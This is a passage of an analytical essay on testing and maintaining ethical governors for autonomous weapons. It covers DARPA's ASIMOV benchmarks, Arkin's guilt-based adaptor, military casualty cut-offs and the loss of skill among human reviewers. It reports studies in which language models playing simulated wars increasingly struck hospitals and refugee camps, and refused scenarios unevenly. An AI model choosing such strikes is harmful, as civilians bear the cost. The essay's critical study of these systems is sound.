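The calculation also assumes that the cases are independent and resemble the ones the robot will meet. Three hundred cemetery cases with different numbers of mourners would mostly test the same constraint. Suppose funerals in open fields make up 2 percent of the situations in which the robot should hold fire, and the governor gets all of them wrong. If the test includes none of these funerals, the true error rate could be about 3 percent despite the perfect score. More trials would not reveal this unless someone thought to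 include such a funeral.

Mistakes in marking also weaken the result. If the examiners notice only half of the wrongful permissions, 300 apparently clean trials rule out only error rates above about 2 percent. If the examiners and programmers share a misunderstanding of the law, the examiners may notice none of the mistakes it causes, and the trials would then put no limit on how often those mistakes occur.

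### DARPA's attempt to measure readiness

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has funded a more ambitious kind of test. Its call for proposals, *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024), sets out a 24-month programme to measure how ethically difficult a particular use of an autonomous weapon would be and how ready a particular system is for that use. The readiness scale is modelled on the levels engineers use to describe how mature a technology is.

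In December 2024, DARPA (2024) announced contracts with seven teams, including Lockheed Martin, the software company Kitware and the University of New South Wales, to develop tests, not weapons. "We don’t know if what we’re trying to do is even possible," said T. J. Klausutis, the programme manager. In Arizona State University's *ASU researchers awarded DARPA contract to develop framework for measuring ethical readiness*, Deane-Peter Baker, who leads the New South Wales project, says that international debate has so far stayed general and that his team wants to evaluate particular systems.

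Each team has to build a simulator that generates scenes as cameras, infrared sensors, laser scanners and radar would record them. The teams can vary a scene thousands of times and make it harder, for instance by reducing communications, changing the rules of engagement or adding enemy deception. The second phase can include feigned surrender and orders that create dilemmas under the laws of war. DARPA also wants access to the intermediate steps of the weapon's reasoning. This would help testers catch right answers reached for the wrong reason, as when a drone spares the soldiers in the cemetery only because it has mistaken them for civilians.

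DARPA gives a prominent role to commander's intent, which is what the commander wants an operation to achieve, and lists it among the things to measure, alongside rules of engagement, no-strike lists and estimates of collateral damage. According to DARPA, its recent programmes performed better when they explicitly included military values. Testing for intent makes sense, because a drone sent to stop a tank column should not chase a single damaged tank into a village. But an attack can fulfil the commander's intent and still be unlawful. If a benchmark averaged all these measures into one score, high marks for following the commander's intent could hide low marks for protecting civilians. A separate advisory group on ethics and law reviews the teams' work, which may reduce this risk.

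DARPA also set targets for the benchmarks. By the end of the first phase, a benchmark should score 80 percent of the scenarios and give repeatable results 68 percent of the time. Both targets rise to 95 percent in the second phase. In DARPA's example of repeatability, a benchmark that gives the same score to 30 of 50 nearly identical scenarios gets 60 percent. This measures consistency, and a benchmark that put every drone at the top level would be perfectly consistent. DARPA's formal definition refers to returning the "correct" level, which requires someone to decide which level is correct.

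### A readiness score for a simulated drone

*REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, May 2026) presents a benchmark of this kind. The team includes Kitware staff, and the paper uses ASIMOV's readiness levels and ethical principles, although it credits DARPA's funding without naming the programme. The principles require a system to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Diller and colleagues broke these down into 135 things that a simulator can measure, such as whether a drone detects a particular vehicle.

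Each measurement has an ethical difficulty from 0 to 100. In the example for detecting vehicles, the difficulty depends on the time of day, rain, fog and the drone's altitude. These affect how hard a vehicle is to see, but they have little to do with whether anyone may attack it. The easiest factor sets the overall difficulty, so passing a test never certifies a drone for anything harder than the test's easiest condition. This is cautious for certification, but it is a misleading way to describe a mission, because a flight at high altitude through thick fog would have a difficulty of only 10 if there was no rain.

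The scoring has another odd effect. A group of measurements takes the difficulty of the easiest one that the drone passed, and a separate figure, which Diller and colleagues call confidence, records the share it passed. Their worked example has three measurements:

| Run | Difficulty 30 | Difficulty 50 | Difficulty 80 | Score | Share passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pass | Pass | Pass | 30 | 100% |
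| 2 | Fail | Pass | Pass | 50 | 67% |

In the second run, the drone failed the easiest measurement, but its score went up. Diller and colleagues report the two figures separately so that the failure stays visible, but a buyer who looked only at the score would prefer the worse run. The "confidence" is just a pass rate, unlike the 95 percent confidence in the calculation above. Each failure in a group counts equally, so failing to protect a bystander would lower the rate no more than failing to spot a truck.

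Diller and colleagues tried the benchmark on a simulated quadcopter that searched for and reported military equipment, such as a mobile radar. They ran 215 configurations with different numbers of civilians at different distances. The drone classified people and vehicles well and usually completed its mission. But it often marked targets close to bystanders, even in easy scenarios, so Diller and colleagues concluded that nobody should deploy it where bystanders are likely.

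This result is useful because the mission success rate alone would have hidden the problem, but it depends on a rule that people chose. The laws of war do not forbid every attack near a bystander, so a designer who wanted the drone to weigh proportionality would have marked some of those decisions as correct.

*Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (2025) describes a way to derive some of these standards automatically. An autonomous weapon would simulate scenarios that vary in proportionality and in protection for its own side, calculate a weight for each of these two factors, and then decide whether to fire. People would not have to choose the weights by hand, but they would still have to decide how to measure proportionality and justify letting weights derived this way determine whom the weapon may kill.

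### Language models in a simulated war

A language model could replace some of the governor's hand-written rules with judgment learned from examples. For *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, published in October 2025, Toby Drinkall of the Oxford Internet Institute tested how three models choose targets. In each simulation, one model controlled all six fictional countries in a 14-turn air war. Each turn, a country could choose up to three of 30 actions, not counting messages. Half of the actions were strikes: five on military targets, five on civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps, and five on dual-use targets such as bridges and power stations. Drinkall ran 30 simulations with each model, ten set in the South China Sea, ten in Eastern Europe and ten in the Middle East.

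He turned the law into scores by categorizing each target beforehand. Any strike on a civilian target broke the principle of distinction. Dual-use targets were a grey zone, because attacking them can be lawful.

| Measure | LLaMA-3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulations with at least one civilian strike | 67% | About a third | 17% |
| Average number of dual-use strikes per simulation | 17.4 | 16.8 | 14.8 |
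| Chance of a civilian strike on a given turn, turns 1 to 4 | 6.7% | 0.8% | 0% |
| Chance of a civilian strike on a given turn, turns 10 to 14 | 47.3% | 16.0% | 12.7% |

The models hit civilian targets much more often as the war went on, so a test that stopped after four turns would have made Gemini look perfect. The region made little difference to civilian strikes. Drinkall acknowledges that the models may have been more aggressive because strikes made up half of their options. He also had no human players for comparison.

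To measure moral harm, Drinkall gave each civilian and dual-use target a fixed number of expected deaths, averaged from three of the deadliest attacks on that kind of target in the previous decade. This gave 30 for a railway station and 210 for a hospital. Across all three models, the average for the strikes they chose rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. The numbers do not depend on warnings, the time of day or how many people live nearby. Military targets have no number, so bombing a command bunker under an apartment block would add nothing to the harm score. The published tables also give a refugee camp two values, 86 and 64, so the standard seems to contain a mistake.

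The benchmark is best at detecting violations that nobody would dispute. The menu describes a strike on a refugee camp as "causing extensive civilian harm", and a model that chooses that option has plainly failed. But the scoring does not weigh civilian harm against military advantage, so it does not show whether a model can apply the proportionality rule.

### Newer models and their examiners

All three models are now old. *WARBENCH* is the closest equivalent for 2026 models, though its results are not directly comparable. It uses scenarios from real conflicts since 1945, with the names removed. Claude Opus 4.6 complied with the laws of war most often, followed by GPT-5.4 Pro, at 88.5 percent of scored decisions, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 85.0 percent. Disproportionate force was the most common violation, at 38 percent of the total across all nine models.

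Three military law experts wrote the checklists for marking the answers. They turned proportionality into specific items based on earlier cases, so that markers did not have to decide what "excessive" meant. The markers therefore used written rules to assess judgment that the models were supposed to exercise without them. If McDowell is right that no list of rules captures good judgment, a model would sometimes lose marks for exercising good judgment.

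Three language models, GPT-5.4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2, then applied the checklists and decided on compliance by majority vote. All three were also among the models tested. A model's own vote was not enough to pass it, but models trained on similar material may overlook the same things.

The results also depend on which version of a model is tested. Llama-3.2-3B already had the lowest compliance in the test, and when the researchers compressed it to run on weaker hardware, its compliance fell by about three-quarters, to 7.5 percent. An army would therefore have to test the exact version that runs on the drone.

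The models sometimes refused to answer for reasons unrelated to the law. The commercial models refused every scenario based on the Arab–Israeli conflict, while no model refused a scenario set in the former Soviet Union. In a governor, refusing would presumably mean holding fire, so a drone could be more restrained in one war than in another.

*ARMOR 2025* (2026), a multiple-choice test of military doctrine, suggests that developers could use the test to train small models only to flag violations in the plans of larger ones. This would bring language models closer to Arkin's design, with the small model acting as a learned governor. But if the same questions were used for both training and testing, a model might score well only because it had memorised the answers. The researchers also warn that even strong results on their test do not show that a model is ready for autonomous use.

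A learned governor would be much harder to verify than the prototype. It has no short list of statements to check in every combination, so most of the evidence would have to come from testing a sample of cases. The best compliance rate in *WARBENCH* is 92 percent, far below the 99 percent that 300 trials without a failure could support, although the benchmark's scenarios may be harder than an ordinary mission.

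Such a governor might, however, handle cases that nobody had written rules for. A good language model might well hold fire on the soldiers burying a comrade in the unmarked field, even without a rule about funerals. An examiner who thought the soldiers were lawful targets would mark that as a wrongful refusal, while one who thought armies should leave mourners alone would mark it as correct.

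## Keeping the governor correct after it is fielded

A governor that passes every test when an army fields it can still give wrong verdicts a year later. Arkin's team stored the laws of war in long-term memory because they did not expect those laws to change much, and they were right about the treaties. The prototype's hospital rule copies a sentence of the Fourth Geneva Convention that has not changed since 1949.

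Armies change their reading of the treaties more often than the treaties themselves change. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual used to state that customary law contains no presumption of civilian status. In July 2023 the Pentagon rewrote the passage, and commanders must now presume that a person is protected unless the available information indicates a lawful target. A careful officer might respond by raising the governor's certainty threshold for identifying combatants, even without a new treaty.

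Orders change even faster. Defense One's *Protecting Civilians Still Matters in Great-Power Conflict* (2019) recalls General Stanley McChrystal's warning in Afghanistan that civilian deaths could turn tactical victories into strategic defeats. The US military began formally tracking and investigating reports of civilian casualties and limited night operations. The official method of estimating harm also changes. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) replaced a version from October 2012, so a governor that followed the American method would have needed an update after about three years.

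An enemy can also undermine a good rule by learning it and exploiting it. Suppose a drone sees ten gatherings of enemy soldiers in cemeteries each month, nine of them funerals and one a planning meeting. The rule against attacking in cemeteries then protects mostly mourners. If the enemy notices and moves 30 more meetings into cemeteries, only nine of the 40 gatherings are funerals, and the unchanged rule mostly protects planning meetings. Deleting the rule would expose the nine funerals to attack, so someone has to decide what to do, but nothing in the governor would alert them that the pattern had changed.

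### Looser limits under the same rules

The governor can also become more permissive without anyone touching a constraint. Take 100 proposed strikes, each with only one workable weapon and release position. Forty would cause no collateral damage, 30 would cause low damage, 20 medium and 10 high. The prototype's table of permitted harm gives these results, where the last column assumes one civilian death for low damage, five for medium and 20 for high:

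| Military necessity level | Strikes permitted | Expected civilian deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 0 |
| 2 | 70 | 30 |
| 3 or 4 | 90 | 130 |
| 5 | 100 | 330 |

Moving every target from level 2 to level 5 increases strikes by 43 percent and deaths elevenfold, because the table blocked the most harmful strikes at level 2. The death figures are invented, but any realistic figures would show the same pattern.

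The two-key lock protects only long-term memory, so it would not prevent this. It can also happen without bad intentions. If the governor blocks an attack on a convoy and the convoy's troops kill five soldiers that night, the commander may well enter 3 for the next convoy instead of 2. The convoys may have become more important, or the commander may be angry, and the number alone doesn't show which. A reviewer could find out only by comparing similar targets over time and asking why a three-truck convoy was rated 2 in spring and 4 by autumn.

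People can quietly make the governor more permissive by lowering the certainty threshold, removing a shrine from the list of landmarks, or redefining "low" to cover five deaths instead of one.

### Limits that armies have used

Arkin's table was hypothetical, but armies have used real numbers. In an article for WBUR (2016), the political scientist Neta Crawford described the American cut-off, called the "Non-Combatant Casualty Cut-Off Value". According to Defense Daily, if planners expected a strike to kill more civilians than the cut-off, the strike commander had to appeal to a higher authority, who could be as senior as the defense secretary. The process was supposed to take account of the target's value, how crowded the area was, and nearby buildings such as homes and mosques.

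A cut-off of this kind determines who must approve a strike but does not forbid the strike. Michael Gordon reported in The New York Times in July 2003 that during the invasion of Iraq the defense secretary had to approve any strike expected to kill more than 30 civilians. Commanders proposed more than 50 such strikes, and all were approved.

The number also changed during the war against Islamic State. USA Today reported in April 2016 that commanders could accept up to ten expected civilian deaths in some areas, where the limit had usually been lower. CNN reported that they had been willing to accept up to 50 for a strike on a bank in Mosul that January. General Joseph Dunford, then the most senior US officer, defended the campaign, telling reporters that his forces planned with proportionality and were very careful about civilian casualties, according to WBUR.

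In 2018 the Pentagon removed the cut-off value from its doctrine, which Defense Daily says attracted little attention. Officials later discussed whether to restore it or use a non-numerical alternative. Human commanders could follow one such as "take particular care in cities", but a governor could not use it until somebody had turned it into a number.

Reports about Israel describe a much larger change. According to a New York Times investigation published in December 2024, an order issued within hours of Hamas's attack on October 7, 2023, allowed mid-ranking officers to risk up to 20 civilian lives in each strike. In earlier conflicts in Gaza, officers had often approved strikes only if they expected no civilian harm, and the limit had rarely reached ten. The newspaper also reported that the military tightened some of the new limits from November. In April 2024, +972 Magazine had reported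 limits of 15 or 20 civilians for a junior Hamas member and more than 100 for a senior commander, citing unnamed intelligence officers.

The Israeli military told the Times that its rules had changed after October 7 but that its forces had complied with the law. In response to the +972 report, it said it assessed each target individually and did not attack when the expected harm was excessive. The reports rely heavily on anonymous officers, and a high limit does not prove that any particular strike was unlawful. But the military's acknowledgement confirms that an army can change its rules within hours while the treaties stay the same. The equivalent in Arkin's prototype would be changing the definition of "low" from five deaths to 20.

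### The ethical adaptor

Arkin designed the ethical adaptor to restrain the robot when its strikes do more harm than predicted. The adaptor keeps a running score called guilt. Arkin and colleagues explain that the word refers only to this number and that the robot feels nothing.

After a strike, the robot estimates the harm it has done from its own sensors, reports from commanders on the ground and any other intelligence. For each type of harm $i$, such as civilian casualties or damage to buildings, the adaptor compares the observed harm $d_i$ with the governor's earlier estimate $\hat d_i$. Guilt rises if the difference is larger than a set tolerance $t_i$:

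$$d_i - \hat d_i > t_i.$$

Criticism from operators or other friendly personnel can also raise it. To work out the size of the increase, Arkin and colleagues adapted a psychological model of how likely a person is to feel guilty:

$$\text{guilt added} = a\,(\beta - \theta).$$

Here $\beta$ is a weighted total of what went wrong, $\theta$ is a threshold that someone sets for the robot before the mission, and $a$ is a scaling factor that falls as the mission becomes more important. The demonstration used these weights:

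| Component of $\beta$ | Weight |
|---|---|
| Friendly casualties | Infinite |
| Civilian casualties | 1 |
| Civilian casualties beyond what the target's military necessity allows | 50 |
| Damage to buildings beyond what the target's military necessity allows | 25 |

In the demonstration, a simulated helicopter drone drops a guided bomb, expecting no civilian casualties and no excessive damage. Ground troops then find two dead civilians, and the drone sees a badly damaged building nearby. The mission has medium importance, so $a$ is 0.75, and the example leaves out $\theta$. Since there are no friendly casualties, the increase is

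$$0.75 \times (2 \times 1 + 1 \times 50 + 1 \times 25) = 57.75.$$

Guilt now exceeds the threshold for bombs, so the adaptor switches them off. The drone attacks a second target with a Hellfire missile and again kills more civilians than estimated. Guilt reaches the maximum of 100, and the adaptor switches off every weapon. The drone can still do reconnaissance, but it cannot fire again until an operator overrides the adaptor or people review the mission after the drone returns.

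During a mission, only an operator can lower the robot's guilt value, and the most destructive weapons have the lowest thresholds. It is sensible for an automatic correction to work in this direction, because a false alarm disables a weapon but does not make the robot more dangerous to civilians. Arkin and colleagues claim only that this is better than no such mechanism, and they call the numbers arbitrary placeholders.

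Even with better numbers, the adaptor would respond to the difference between expected and actual harm, not the total harm. If the governor expects a strike to kill 20 civilians and it kills 20, the difference is zero and guilt does not rise. At necessity level 5, where the table sets no limit, the robot could keep repeating such strikes. The adaptor therefore does not protect against people gradually loosening the limits.

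Raising the necessity level also weakens the adaptor. The same bombing would add 77 points on a mission of low importance but only 38.5 on one of high importance, where $a$ is 0.5. Disarming the drone would take two such strikes at low or medium importance and three at high importance.

The demonstration also departs from the table of weights. In the example, two deaths and one damaged building count as low collateral damage, which the governor's table allows at medium necessity. Under the written definition, the last two components would therefore be zero and guilt would rise by only 1.5 points. Arkin and colleagues reached 57.75 by measuring the excess against the earlier prediction of no harm. An engineer who implemented the written definition would build a far more lenient adaptor than the one they demonstrated.

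The infinite weight could cause a worse failure. When there are no friendly casualties, the published sum multiplies this weight by zero, which gives "not a number" in standard computer arithmetic. Any test of whether the sum exceeds 100 then comes out false, so a careless programmer could build an adaptor that never switches anything off. A separate rule for friendly casualties is an easy fix, provided someone notices the problem.

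The adaptor does not change the constraints. Arkin and colleagues suggest that a review after the mission could add new prohibitions, but they had not built this. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* describes a more ambitious kind of "machine guilt", which would prompt a robot to revise its understanding of the situations where it went wrong. Arkin's drone would lose the use of its bombs after hitting a funeral in a field, but on its next mission its constraints would be no more likely to stop it from hitting another.

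### Counting the dead

The adaptor needs a reliable count of the harm. In the demonstration, ground troops found the two bodies. If no troops had been there, the drone would have had data only on the building. Its guilt value would have risen by 18.75 instead of 57.75, and it might have kept its bombs.

In the war against Islamic State, which was fought largely from the air, counts of civilian deaths differed widely. WBUR reported in January 2016 that the United States had acknowledged 15 civilian deaths from about 7,400 strikes. By November 2017, the US-led coalition put the total since 2014 at at least 801, while the monitoring group Airwars estimated at least 5,961, according to MPR News' *Coalition strikes killed more than 800 civilians in fight against ISIS* (2017). The coalition still had 695 cases open.

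According to the next month's figures from CENTCOM, the US command responsible for the region, the coalition finished assessing 218 reports of civilian casualties. It rejected 207 as not credible, found that five were duplicates, and accepted six, which added 13 deaths to the official count. A rejected report could still be true, since investigators may have lacked evidence. When Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal visited nearly 150 strike sites in northern Iraq for The New York Times Magazine in 2017, they found that about one strike in five had killed civilians, more than 31 times the rate the coalition acknowledged.

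An adaptor that relied on the official count would hardly ever have disarmed a drone in that war, while one that relied on Airwars or site visits would have done so far more often. Investigations also took months, and the adaptor works within a single mission, so most of the evidence about past strikes would arrive too late for it. People would have to use that evidence to correct the governor between missions.

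### Matthias on who sets the reference

In *Algorithmic moral control of war robots* (2011), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argues that comparing Arkin's ethical governor to Watt's steam-engine governor is dangerously misleading because it overlooks a clash of interests. The owner of a steam engine wants the governor to work, because an engine that runs too fast may wreck the mill. An army may gain from a looser governor, since its robots can then attack more targets while most of the extra harm falls on other people. Matthias concludes that effective control is impossible under Arkin's proposal.

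He also objects to treating ethics as negative feedback, in which a device measures how far behaviour has strayed from a reference and pushes it back. A steam engine has a desired speed, but someone has to supply the "reference ethical action" for a robot. He thinks this model also overlooks conscience and dissent. In 1960, the American drug regulator Frances Kelsey rightly refused to approve thalidomide, even though its manufacturer pressed her repeatedly and the feedback from people around her favoured approval.

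The feedback model describes the prototype's adaptor better than its governor, because the governor doesn't measure the results of its shots. The adaptor's reference is the robot's own prediction of harm, which strengthens Matthias's point about interests. At level 5, an operator who wanted to keep the weapons working could make the estimator overstate the expected deaths, so that the observed deaths would never exceed the prediction.

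In *Wir müssten schon über ein alternatives Universum reden*, a German interview (Reisener and Lehr, 2012), Matthias says that a secret circle of military officials who answer to no democratic body writes the rules of engagement. Moral rules should be impartial, he says, so they must sometimes favour the enemy, and an army has a reason to avoid writing rules that do. The code is also secret, so neither the public nor the enemy can check whether it follows even the rules the army claims to use. He wants independent outsiders to design the moral component and wants the public to be able to inspect the whole program.

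Matthias also says the rules can contradict each other. He cites two rules from the Kosovo war that Arkin reproduces in his book. One protects civilians and civilian objects, and the other makes enemy aircraft in enemy airspace lawful targets, which Matthias takes to include airliners. Arkin's design resolves this contradiction safely because a prohibition always overrides an obligation. If the perception system correctly identified an airliner as civilian, the governor would hold fire.

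Armies sometimes gain from restraint, so his claim that effective control is impossible goes too far. Defense One cites research by Andrew Shaver and Jacob Shapiro, who found that civilians in Iraq in 2007 and 2008 shared less intelligence with US forces after civilians were harmed. A commander who depends on tips from villagers has a selfish reason to keep the governor's limits tight. But that incentive is weaker when the army doesn't need the local population's help or the country believes it is fighting for survival, so an army could loosen those limits in a later war.

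Arkin's more recent work has not removed the problem. In *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and colleagues propose a readiness score in which 0 means that a use is illegal and 1 means minimal legal compliance "as defined by a JAG lawyer" (a military lawyer). Higher numbers show improvement, and letters mark abilities beyond what the law requires, such as deliberately reducing civilian harm. Two of the four researchers work for Lockheed Martin, and DARPA paid for the work. These ties don't make the score wrong, but the military would still be setting the standard by which it judged its own weapons.

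### Inspecting a log

Arkin's best answer is that a governor's rules and records are much easier to inspect than a soldier's motives. Investigators may never find out whether a soldier who shot a farmer saw a rifle, panicked or wanted revenge. If a robot shot the farmer, they could read the certainty the perception system reported, the threshold, the active constraints and the name of the person who set the necessity level.

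Investigators can also rerun past cases. For example, they could take last month's 90 permitted strikes, change the necessity level from 3 to 2, and identify the 20 that the program would then have blocked. A platoon asked what it would have done last month under stricter orders could not give an equally reliable answer.

Matthias concedes that reprogramming a machine can reliably prevent a specific fault from recurring, though other faults may appear, whereas a prison sentence doesn't necessarily make an offender a better person. But he doubts that armies will allow independent inspectors.

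Publishing everything, as Matthias wants, would also reveal to the enemy which cemeteries are safe. One compromise is to give outside inspectors confidential access, much as the Red Cross visits prisoners of war without publishing what it finds. The enemy would learn less, but the public would have to trust the inspectors. Even a complete log would not include a commander's reason for entering 4 for an ordinary convoy, unless the program made the commander write it down.

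### What upkeep takes

Reviewers need to look for two kinds of mistake, shots the governor should have blocked and shots it should have allowed. Complaints about each will come from very different people. If the governor wrongly refuses to fire and soldiers die, their unit will complain to a commander it knows. If it wrongly permits a strike, the complaint may come from a bereaved family in enemy territory, and judging by the coalition's figures, such complaints rarely succeed. Reviewers who responded only to complaints would probably loosen the rules a little each year, even if they were all honest.

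Random sampling would help. Suppose a fleet's governors permit 100 shots in a month and refuse 900. Reviewers could study every permitted shot and pick 90 of the refusals at random. If 5 percent of refusals are wrong, the chance that the sample contains at least one is

$$1 - 0.95^{90} \approx 0.99.$$

If two people spend two hours on each of these 190 cases, the work takes 760 hours a month, or roughly five full-time staff. An army that can buy a fleet of armed drones can afford that. At least some of the reviewers should come from outside the units that use the drones. The Pentagon has some experience with this kind of review. *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2010) was the work of academic researchers and military professionals, and drew on research throughout Afghanistan. In December 2017, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs ordered a Department of Defense review that covered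 three years of US air and artillery strikes and examined how the military checked and investigated reports of civilian deaths.

Someone must then have the authority to change the rules. The prototype's overrides suggest a good model, because one operator can stop a shot but forcing one takes two people. Any commander could likewise tighten a limit immediately, while loosening it would require approval from an independent body outside the chain of command. This should apply to necessity levels, damage categories and certainty thresholds as well as to the treaty rules in long-term memory. A looser limit could expire after 30 days unless the independent body renewed it, so that an order issued in the first hours of a war did not become permanent by default.

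Software could help keep the rules up to date. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, propose registering autonomous systems, including weapons, and checking each act against the law in force at that moment. This would prevent a robot from using outdated orders, at least while it could receive updates, but people would still have to decide what the orders should be.

The meetings in cemeteries show why new cases need legal argument as well as data. A lawyer might propose allowing attacks on a cemetery once the enemy has used it for military purposes. Another would ask how many meetings count as use, whether one in March still counts in June, and what the drone should do if a real funeral begins during a meeting. Reviewers could settle these questions for one cemetery and then face different ones when the enemy started meeting in schools.

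### Reviewers who no longer make the decisions

All of this requires people who are good at judging attacks. Even defenders of autonomous weapons assume such people will be available. *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons* expects good results from "experienced operators well versed in the laws of armed conflict". Dakota Digital Academy's *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* praises Arkin's design because the robot would warn its operator of a possible war crime, but the operator still has to judge whether the warning is right. Today's officers gained their experience by making decisions about attacks themselves. If governors make most of those decisions for the next 15 years, the officers who review the governors in 2041 may have made very few.

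The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in "Ironies of Automation" (1983). Automation leaves people to handle the cases the machine cannot, while taking away the daily practice that would prepare them.

Evidence from other professions supports her. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with much of the automation switched off. The pilots' hand flying was a little rusty but mostly sound. They had more trouble with mental tasks that the automation usually handled, such as keeping track of their position and deciding what to do next. In a 2025 study of four Polish medical centres, Budzyń and colleagues found that doctors working without AI detected precancerous growths in 28.4 percent of colonoscopies before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4 percent afterwards. This was a before-and-after comparison, so a change in patients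 or workload may explain some of the fall.

Neither study involved targeting, and no one has measured how years of using a governor would affect an officer's judgment. The closest military example is the Patriot missile system, which shot down a British and an American aircraft in 2003, killing three airmen. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who studied the incidents, found that crews had trained in routine drills and had too little expertise to recognise when the system was wrong. This is evidence of poor training rather than lost skill, but a reviewer who could not recognise the governor's mistakes would be in much the same position.

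Training could replace some of the practice. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded in 2009 that people develop expert intuition when a task has regular patterns and they get prompt, reliable feedback. Recognising a surrender fits this description fairly well. An officer could watch hundreds of recorded cases in a simulator and find out after each one whether the soldier had really given up.

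Simulator training is poorly suited to proportionality, because there is no agreed answer to give as feedback. Officers would learn only whether they had agreed with the simulator's designers. If those designers had also written the governor's table, the training would teach future reviewers to approve the limits they were supposed to question. Simulation could still teach them to ask whether the intelligence is out of date or whether anyone is in the taxi.

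Reviewing real cases is better practice for this, since reviewers have to defend their judgments to colleagues who disagree. But reviewers should decide before they see the governor's verdict. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) showed 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI. The most experienced radiologists were right about 82 percent of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46 percent of the time when it was wrong. Reviewers who saw "permitted" at the top of the file would probably miss many wrongful permissions. Supervisors could also slip in a few invented cases with obvious errors, as airports test screeners by adding fake weapons to luggage scans.

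Case review still lacks the pressure of a live decision, because the reviewer knows the attack is over. An army could keep more of the skill by having officers decide some real attacks themselves, while the governor runs in the background with its verdict hidden until they have chosen. The governor could still block a shot that broke a clear prohibition. Any other disagreement between an officer and the governor would give reviewers a case to debate.
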